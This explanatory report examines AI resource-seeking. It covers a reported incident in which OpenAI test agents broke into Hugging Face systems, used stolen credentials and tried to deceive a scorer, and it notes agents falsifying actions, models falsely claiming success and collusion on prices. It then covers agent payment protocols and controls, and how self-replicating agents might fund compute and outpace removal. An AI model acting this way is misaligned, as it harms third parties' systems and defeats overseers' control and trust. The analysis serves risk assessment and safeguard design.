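The first explanation was that the agents were looking for answers to copy. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. It also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August report likewise describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

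Wijk and colleagues found a less direct motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent most of their later effort learning how this scorer worked and how to deceive it, and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

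An AI model sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and could give an agent more than one tag. It tagged 97 as seeking the scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators had no time to check these tags carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives its behaviour. Still, even if a fair number of the tags were wrong, most of the agents would probably still count as seeking the scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to it.

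The agents also understood that nobody had authorised this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back, including one that avoided the attack entirely and another that decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That description fits because the agents were pursuing a passing score, whereas OpenAI wanted them to show that they could exploit a particular weakness.

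Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were ones that no model has ever solved, though such tasks make up only 22% of OpenAI's internal tests (198 of 898). Some of them have no solution of the kind the test demands. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join the board the longer it let them reason. This matches the exception to the small-task objection, since a small goal did not limit the search for resources when the agents could not reach it by the permitted route.

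OpenAI's records also support the idea that training can teach the habit. In one training task, an agent had to give a social-media post a particular time, but the page offered no way to set it. The agent obtained administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during part of it. In July, the agents may have reasoned about what would be useful, but training had already rewarded them for looking beyond the tools they were given.

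### How strong the evidence is

Many of the 700 agents in the attack were following others, so they are not 700 independent confirmations of the instrumental convergence thesis. Only a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched attacked Hugging Face, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined. One agent found a way in, others reproduced it, and hundreds followed. Some cited requests from other agents or a wish to help their peers. The research model had also learned to collaborate in training. The spread of the attack is therefore as much evidence of imitation and teamwork as of each agent's own reasoning about resources.

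Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and these agents made errors. About 7% of the records contained actions that the agents under investigation had falsified, though the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

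OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. In its own follow-up tests, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is a large effect if it holds up outside OpenAI. But the conditions behind the incident are not especially unusual. OpenAI says it is hard to make every training problem solvable as intended, and developers want agents that persist and work together. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot", giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

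Evidence from deliberate experiments is weaker. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control. Three authors separately rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would carry over to real use. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label for the state of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability, meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations.

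Resource-seeking is not one of the eight properties. The reviewers rated the two closest, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and self-preservation, weakly plausible. They rated autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running, only "speculative" because the two studies gave conflicting evidence. The review covers AI systems up to mid-2025, so it does not assess the models in the July incident. The reviewers also stress that weak experiments do not refute the theoretical argument.

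No study in the review scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The July incident is stronger by that standard, because the agents broke into a real company's systems and nobody had staged the opportunity. It is weaker as a measure of resource-seeking in general, since the test was about hacking, which involves gaining access to machines. In the ROME case, mining had nothing to do with the assigned tasks, which makes it better evidence on that point, but the published account has too little detail to show what caused the mining.

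### Serving a task or accumulating

An agent that takes machines to finish a task should abandon them if they turn out to be useless, while one that accumulates resources for their own sake would keep them and look for more. The July record fits the first description much better. One agent that coordinated much of the work on the message board treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible route to the programs it had to attack. When other agents found no connection between the two, it seemed to drop the idea, although it may also have run out of its allowance. After Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents waited or told the others that access was gone.

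Some agents even gave up resources of their own, which an agent that wanted compute for its own sake would not have done. Each had a limited budget for its run, in effect an allowance of compute. Several risked their runs, or ended them early, to try experiments that could help other agents learn about the scorer. One with a very large budget left reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed its own attempt was already spoiled, so the remaining compute had little value to it.

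Nobody has yet documented an AI system accumulating resources for their own sake. The mining during ROME's training comes closest, because mining turns compute into money that could be kept for later. But the Alibaba team reports no sign that the model meant to keep or spend anything.

This is less reassuring than it may sound, because Omohundro and Bostrom never claimed that AI systems would want resources for their own sake. They predicted that systems would take resources as a means to other goals, as the agents did in July. Nobody has tested, in comparable conditions, a system whose goal lasts for months or has no upper limit. With such a system, pursuing the goal and accumulating resources could look much the same to an observer.

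The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials come somewhat closer to that case, since these might prove useful later. Resources can also accumulate without any one agent hoarding them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used it to regain administrator access, six days after Hugging Face had shut the earlier agents out.

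## AI systems that spend and invest other people's money

Unlike the agents in the July incident, which took what nobody had given them, most agents that spend money have permission to do so. The difficulty is showing how far that permission goes. The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a saved card, but then the seller cannot tell what the owner agreed to. In early 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through a web browser, to find the cheapest eggs for delivery. Currency's *When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026) recounts that Operator bought a carton without asking him, for $31 including delivery. OpenAI had built in confirmation steps, but they did not trigger.

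### One purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 produces signed records, called mandates, but does not move money itself. Other firms check the mandates before the money moves through a card network, bank or digital currency. Version 0.2, which the payments company Eco dates to April 2026, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the AI agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

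AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of a pair of limited-edition gold trainers priced at $199. If the user wants the agent to buy them unattended, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts both mandates, which name the shoes, the permitted shop and a maximum of $200.
2. The user reads the drafts on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code rather than a language model, and approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The software signs these "open" mandates and ties them to the agent's own key, so nobody else can use them. In the example, the checkout mandate expires after an hour.
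3. The user leaves. The agent finds the shoes, and the merchant sends back a signed basket with the price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket. A cryptographic fingerprint links them to the basket and to what the user signed.
5. The credential provider, the firm that supplies the user's payment details, checks the signatures, the amount and the payee. The card network may check them too. The provider then issues a token for this purchase.
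6. The merchant checks that the basket has not changed and that it meets the user's conditions.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts.

If the merchant is unsure whether the basket meets the conditions, it can refuse and bring the user back to approve the purchase in person.

AP2 spreads the checks over several firms because its designers do not trust the agent. They consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in the text an agent reads hijack it, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires every party to run its checks in ordinary code. A hijacked agent might still choose the wrong colour if the user had allowed several, but it could not spend $500 or pay a different shop.

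Users can also restrict which cards the agent uses, when it pays, how often it repeats a payment and how much it spends in total. A total budget works only if someone keeps a running total of earlier payments. The documentation defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so the $200 limit for the shoes appears as 20000, but another example gives a limit as 100.50. A firm that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the user intended.

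### One purchase under x402

The second protocol, x402, suits purchases too small for a card, such as a single database answer that costs one cent. Spark's *x402* explains that the protocol is named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that was reserved in 1997 but had no standard use until Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, published x402 in May 2025.

In Coinbase's description of the exchange, the agent requests something from a server, which responds with a price, a recipient and the currencies it accepts. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a service that verifies it. The server then does the work, the facilitator settles the payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and the server delivers the result. The blockchain company Polygon points out that the buyer needs no sign-up,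 access key or contract.

The seller can charge a fixed price, or have the buyer authorise a maximum and then charge only for what was used. The agent's owner plays no part in this exchange, so neither option reflects what the owner wanted, and the owner has to set the overall limit elsewhere. The crudest way is to put only $20 in the agent's wallet, which works well as long as the agent cannot refill the wallet or reach another one. Owners can also combine the two protocols, since AP2's designers provide a sample in which an agent with signed mandates pays through x402.

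### Who bears the loss when the agent errs

AP2's records help establish what happened, but its specification leaves others to resolve disputes. If an agent buys a poor product within the limits its user signed, the user will probably bear the loss, subject to the shop's ordinary duties on returns and faulty goods. If a merchant or credential provider accepts a payment that breaks those limits, the signed mandates are good evidence against that party.

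Cases without a mandate are harder. US law generally limits a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone who gives an agent a card and a shopping task has given it some authority, and a bank could argue that this covered the egg purchase. The rule was also written with human misuse in mind, and courts have little experience of applying it to software. If courts treat the agent as its user's tool, as American law has generally treated programs, the user will have a weak claim against the bank and may have to pursue the agent's developer under its terms of service.

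Under x402 the buyer is more exposed. The protocol's basic exchange has no step for reversing a payment once it has settled, so a buyer who wants the money back must rely on the seller to refund it or sue a seller who may be hard to identify. The seller risks less. It does the work before the payment settles, so it can waste a little computing if settlement fails, but it can then withhold the result.

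### How much agents spend

Card purchases under AP2 leave no public record. Payments over x402 are visible on blockchains, but it is hard to tell who made them. Coinbase reported 165 million payments by April 2026, worth roughly $50 million in total, and 69,000 active agents. The average payment was therefore about 30 cents.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an independent count for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, found 198.9 million settlements worth $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then estimated how much of this came from agents rather than simple scripts. A permissive test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required that the pattern last for months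 and that the payer had either joined a public register of agents or paid more than one seller. The agents' share was 0.6% under the strict test and 7.5% under the permissive one, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million.

The true share could be higher, as Hodge concedes, because an agent that keeps buying one service at one price looks like a script. Even his permissive figure is small. He estimates that agents spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, that would rent between two and six H100s around the clock.

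Some published figures are much larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment with the same technical form, on more blockchains, and found 18.3 million of them in August. Almost all the money went through a single bridge, a service that moves funds between blockchains, and the agents' own spending came to about the price of a used car. A large number of payments can also add up to very little money. CoinGape's *XRP Ledger Sets Milestone* reported 10.9 million payments on one network, worth less than $20,000 in total at the prices it gives. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the number of settlements does not measure adoption at all, because interested parties can manufacture settlements.

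There are some signs of real growth. The median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, according to wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, a German report on research by the analysis firm Chainalysis. The drop suggests that people now create wallets specifically for these payments.

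### What trading software decides

In finance, software has handled far larger sums for decades. How much it decides depends on its job. An execution algorithm takes a buy or sell order from a person or fund and chooses when and where to trade and how to split the order. A market-making program continually sets the prices at which its firm will buy and sell. At some quantitative funds, models also choose which securities to hold and how many. People still approve the strategy, its capital and the risk limits, but rarely individual trades, which happen too fast for that.

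AI in finance more broadly mostly works under closer supervision, or did until recently. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK financial firms said they used AI. About 55% of the uses they reported involved a degree of automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey covered uses as varied as fraud detection and customer service and predates the current generation of agents, so it is a poor guide to how much unsupervised trading AI models now do.

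### When many firms use similar models

Financial authorities worry that if many firms rely on the same few models or data sources, the models could respond to a piece of news in the same way and recommend selling the same assets. Prices would fall, pushing other firms past their risk limits and forcing them to sell too. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, listed such correlations among the main risks in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Bank of England raised the same concern in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), adding that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge risk at once.

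The best precedent is August 2007, when many quantitative share funds lost heavily within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo argued in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) that one or more large funds had probably sold quickly, which hurt others with similar holdings and led them to sell too. The funds had built their models separately, so firms can end up with similar holdings even without a common supplier. A common supplier could make this more likely, and in the UK survey three suppliers accounted for 44% of the outside models that firms reported.

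Some experimental evidence weighs against the concern that AI traders will herd. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested language models in a trading experiment designed to detect herding in people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), they report that the models relied more on their own information than people do and followed the crowd less, although they did herd when told to maximise profit in settings where herding was profitable. However, the experiment tested whether traders copy one another, and the authorities also worry about traders who draw the same conclusion from the same news without seeing each other's orders. Thousands of copies of a model could do this after reading the same headline, even if each copy ignored the crowd.

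Two funds that use the same model may also trade differently because they give it different data, instructions and limits. To judge the risk, a regulator would need to know which firms use which model for which decisions, and whether their orders are similar in a crisis. In a follow-up report in October 2025, the Financial Stability Board found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown.

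### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

One firm's software can do great damage without its competitors' involvement. Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, describes what happened when Knight's software went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

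Knight's order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares had been bought and determined when Power Peg should stop. Knight did not test Power Peg again after the move.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

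When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and could not detect when to stop. The router turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders in 45 minutes. These led to 4 million trades and left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

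A massive trading error cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of trading, and nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The account where Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from.

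### The US and EU rules

The United States already had a rule against this. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, including when customers direct their own trades through it. The broker must have controls that:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
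- block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones

The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The regulator's case against Knight, which settled for $12 million, was its first under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight's review of its controls had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned, and its chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

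Since January 2018, EU rules have also required an emergency stop. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately on every trading venue it uses, and to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Someone at Knight with such a switch, and clear authority to use it, could have cut the 45 minutes short. But checks before each order matter more, because cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, and the remaining loss depends on how fast the system trades and how long people take to act.

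### Which controls suit agents that buy compute

Hard caps carry over best, provided someone other than the agent enforces them. They need some adapting because renting a server starts a charge that continues until someone stops it. An agent that rents 758 H100s at $2.74 an hour spends about $2,100 in the first hour. A limit of $5,000 per order would allow the rental, but the bill would pass $5,000 in the third hour. The cap has to cover the full cost of a fixed rental period, or the provider has to switch the machines off when the money runs out. It should also cover all of an owner's agents together, as the US rule does for a broker's trades. Otherwise, 1,200 agents capped at $50 each could spend $60,000 between them.

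Some checks on single orders also carry over to AI agents. The agent that ran up the DN42 bill installed the same set-up repeatedly, and a test for duplicates might have caught it. It is harder to check whether an order is the right size. A share router can compare what it sends with the number of shares the customer asked for, and the SEC faulted Knight for lacking this comparison. An agent that has to index a network has no such number to work from, and a provider cannot easily tell whether the job needs a $5 server or a rack of them. The owner can supply an upper limit, but someone who knows the work has to choose it.

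Finance also has gatekeepers that compute lacks. Orders reach US stock exchanges through brokers, whom the regulator can hold responsible. An AI agent, by contrast, can rent chips from dozens of providers, each of which sees only the chips it rents out. The bank, card issuer or wallet service that handles all these payments is better placed to enforce a total budget, although it cannot see how the agent uses the chips.

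A company can name a person who answers for each agent and has the power to stop it, much as EU trading firms must trace each order to a trader, desk or client. But an agent that buys anonymously through x402 can't be traced to that person. According to Hodge, public registers let people claim an agent's address, but claims are voluntary and unverified, and most participants don't make them. The payments are also too small to trigger controls based on value and too numerous for controls based on count to work.

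An emergency stop works better for compute than for shares in one respect. Switching off a rented server ends the spending on it, whereas Knight still had billions of dollars of shares to get rid of after its router stopped. To stop all the spending, though, the owner has to know about every server, including any the agent rented elsewhere.

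## Whether an AI system could pay for its own running

A rented server that its owner has forgotten usually stops once nobody pays the bill. It would keep running if the AI agent on it earned money and paid the bill itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a system that could do this and argue that it is "a near-term possibility".

A self-sustaining agent, to use a plainer name, is an AI agent that earns what its running costs and can restart elsewhere, so that it needs no human sponsor. Qu and colleagues require four properties:

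- Operational independence: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains, manages and spends enough money or compute to keep running.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategy or tools when conditions change.

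They also describe four levels on the way there, each of which adds something to the one before.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks on a sponsor's accounts | The sponsor, by ending the program or cancelling its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds money and covers its own costs | The host of its one machine or account, however much money it has |
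| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts copies on new machines and passes on its keys and memory | Anyone who can remove copies faster than they appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and installs changes to its own strategy and code | No single organisation |

An agent does not have to rebel to reach the top level. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer gives it a goal, such as earning money, and then walks away. They accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Their claim that one could appear soon depends on four premises:

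1. An agent can hold money without a bank.
2. It can earn more than it costs.
3. It can get compute.
4. Its copies can appear faster than anyone removes them.

### Holding money without a bank

Any computer can generate the private key for a cryptocurrency wallet, and nobody has to give a name. Qu and colleagues consider such wallets necessary for a self-sustaining agent because nobody can disable them through the blockchain itself. But the firms that issue dollar-linked coins can freeze the coins at a particular address, and whoever runs the agent's server may be able to copy the wallet's key.

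Banks are much harder for an agent to use, because they must establish who their customers are and an agent has no legal identity. Large cryptocurrency exchanges also check identities, so the agent has the same problem when it wants to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Finding customers is difficult too, since most people pay by card or through a platform, and freelance platforms verify the accounts of the people who work there. An agent with only a wallet is limited to customers who will pay in cryptocurrency.

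A person could solve this problem by lending the agent a name and a bank account, but that person could also close the account, so the agent would again have a human sponsor.

Whether an agent can pay for its own running also depends on who can spend from its wallet. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent and its copies. Each copy can keep its own earnings, all the copies can share a wallet that the developer set up, or each can keep a private wallet and pay the developer part of its surplus, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the shared wallet and the tax to come first, because the developer profits from both. With a shared wallet, the developer can also empty it and leave the agents unable to pay for their running.

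### Earning more than it costs

Qu and colleagues give a break-even condition. Over some period, such as a week, an agent pays for itself if:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) probably provides the best evidence of what an AI agent could earn from ordinary online work. The index consists of 240 projects, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, that professionals had already completed. Reviewers compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects.

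Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This was still the highest score in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranking in July 2026. The testers gave Fable 5 a budget of up to $150 per project and the other two new models up to $50. These budgets allow a rough test of the break-even condition. The mean project price was $632.60, so a 15.8% chance of success is worth about $100 per attempt.

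| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Maximum budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |

If every attempt used the full budget, Fable 5 would lose $50 per attempt and need to succeed on about 24% of projects to break even. Opus 4.8 would already earn slightly more than it spent. Actual costs would be lower than the table suggests, because the testers chose budgets that most projects would not use up.

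Revenue would probably be lower too, because agents tend to complete the cheaper projects. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The other agents in the first results show the same pattern. If this pattern still holds, the expected revenue per attempt falls to about $48 for Fable 5 and $25 for Opus 4.8.

Bad luck could also bankrupt an agent that breaks even on average. With a success rate of 15.8%, the chance of ten failures in a row is 18%. Fable 5 could spend $1,500 on those ten attempts and earn nothing.

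An agent in business would also have the costs of finding clients, agreeing on terms and handling complaints. The index leaves out projects that require contact with the client. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) caution that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do a whole job.

Agents are also poor judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tested it on projects that people had already reviewed. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. If an agent used this judge to decide what to deliver, clients would reject about two-thirds of what it sent them, and its ratings would fall.

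Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could specialise in work that it does well and cheaply, and that even a business that is profitable only some of the time might keep it going. This is a fair point, since early agents in the index did well at editing audio, designing logos and programming interactive charts. But the agent's potential clients can rent the same models and use them to do this work themselves.

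If many agents offer the same service, competition should push its price down towards the cost of inference. Freelance markets already show signs of falling prices. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, Upwork acknowledged that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% from a year earlier, while average income per contract fell 13%.

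Cheaper models make the condition easier to meet. Qu and colleagues cite the developer MiniMax's report that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $168 a week. They also cite a LinkedIn post claiming that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If that agent had run all week at a dollar an hour, it would have made a profit of about $32. However, one week's earnings don't show that the income would last, and a platform can stop paying for mass-produced posts at any time.

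### What AI-run shops have earned

Trials with real shops include many of the difficulties that the index leaves out. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, began with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling goods such as tungsten cubes below cost.

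In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better records and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Results improved, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The agent still needed a lot of help. People stocked the shelves, approved purchases and rescued it from bad deals, and many customers were Anthropic employees. In its account, Anthropic does not mention the cost of running the models, which an independent agent would have to pay.

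Reports on two later trials do include that cost. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the founders signed a lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told the agent to make a profit. The shop had lost $13,000 by late April. Luna ordered too many candles and managed the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days.

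According to the German report *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026), the shop had taken in roughly $20,000 after about five months and had just over $60,000 of its budget left. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for use of the model, so the shop would have made no profit even if its goods, rent and staff had been free. The AI bill was about $4,000 a month, which is probably less than a human manager would cost in San Francisco, so weak sales seem to be the larger problem.

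Mona, an AI agent running a café in Stockholm, has done no better. It runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee thought the agent had forgotten earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its working memory.

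The café was still unprofitable in November. Most days it made fewer than ten sales. On many days its takings did not exceed the cost of tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge for their models (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

Andon Labs is more optimistic about simple businesses. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told a Fortune conference that he did not think humans could do much better than the agent running the vending machine, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. He stands to benefit from that conclusion, but he conceded that cafés and shops were messier and that an agent handling many requests at once could become overwhelmed.

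Andon Labs' simulation, Vending-Bench 2, removes the physical work. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with unreliable suppliers and customers who want refunds, and its score is the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports the company's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. In a version where agents compete, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

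Even the winning balance may not be enough to pay for the model. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test, reports that a run produces 60 to 100 million tokens and that the price given in the instructions is $100 per million. A year's output would therefore cost $6,000 to $10,000, or most of that balance.

The competition also showed that a profit target can encourage agents to try to agree on prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent under pressure to cover its costs could drift into spam or fraud if honest work paid too little. Trials with honest shops may therefore understate what an unscrupulous agent could earn.

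### Getting compute without an account

An agent's program, memory and keys fit on a cheap server, but the model it uses needs accelerators. The agent can buy inference from someone who already runs the model, or rent accelerators and run a model itself.

Some sellers of inference accept cryptocurrency, including OpenRouter and AI/ML API, according to Qu and colleagues. These sellers can still require an account, so their customers are not necessarily anonymous. Payment protocols such as x402 could let customers pay without an account. Qu and colleagues also point to new cloud services that rent out servers for cryptocurrency. These providers take a greater risk if they do not know their customers, because a customer could use a server for spam or attacks.

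Buying inference leaves the agent dependent on others. If it uses a closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private, it cannot copy the model to other hardware. The developer can refuse to serve the agent, and a copy of the agent still calls the same model.

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, avoids this dependence but is expensive to run. At October's rate of $2.74 an hour, one H100 costs $66 a day and a server with eight costs $526, or nearly $16,000 a month. That is more than all AI agents together spend through x402 in a month, by Hodge's estimate. A small model might fit on one chip, but it would probably earn less.

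To find out how much of this agents could arrange for themselves, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a set of tests called RepliBench. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* page lists four capabilities that an agent would need in order to copy itself without help:

- obtaining the parameters of its model
- obtaining money or compute
- installing itself on new machines
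- keeping its access to those machines and avoiding human control

The tests consist of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The researchers ran them in closed environments and simulated outside services where possible. In the accompanying paper, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when they used only the hardest versions of the tasks.

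"Did well" is a lenient standard here, meaning that the model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them would pass. Repeated attempts may be harmless when a program fails to install, but a customer who keeps submitting false documents could alert the provider.

The models were good at using providers' websites, choosing a suitable server and sending cryptocurrency. They struggled to set up copies that would keep running. They failed completely at the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a made-up identity document. The institute expected better image generators to raise that score, and a human accomplice could pass the check for the agent. Some models refused tasks or falsely claimed to have finished them, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

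Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in December 2025 that success rates in the institute's self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60%. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported that AI agents had replicated themselves in an experiment.

None of this shows that an agent could find, pay for and keep compute on its own. The institute cautions that even a model that passed every RepliBench task might fail to combine the steps. The tests are better at ruling replication out, because a model that cannot do the individual steps probably cannot replicate, but they provide less reassurance as scores rise.

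### Copies that appear faster than anyone removes them

Qu and colleagues write that an agent's line of copies persists once new copies appear faster than people remove them. That is true of the average number of copies, but any particular line can still die out by chance.

A simple birth-and-death model shows how likely this is. Suppose each copy starts new copies at an average rate s, and people remove each copy at an average rate r, independently of the others. Let q be the probability that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out. The first thing that happens to this copy is either its removal, with probability r/(s + r), or the start of a second copy, with probability s/(s + r). After a removal the line is gone. After a start there are two copies, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability q². So:

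q = r/(s + r) + [s/(s + r)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = r/s. If s is no greater than r, the line is certain to die out. If s is greater than r, the probability that the line dies out is r/s. For n copies the probability is (r/s)ⁿ, because all n lines have to die out.

Suppose that s is 1.2 a week and r is 1 a week. New copies then appear 20% faster than people remove old ones, yet a line that starts with one copy still has an 83% chance of dying out. The chance falls to 16% for a line that starts with ten copies, and it takes 26 to bring it below 1%. After ten weeks, 81% of the lines that started with one copy would have none left, and the rest would have about 39 each on average, which makes the average across all lines 7.4.

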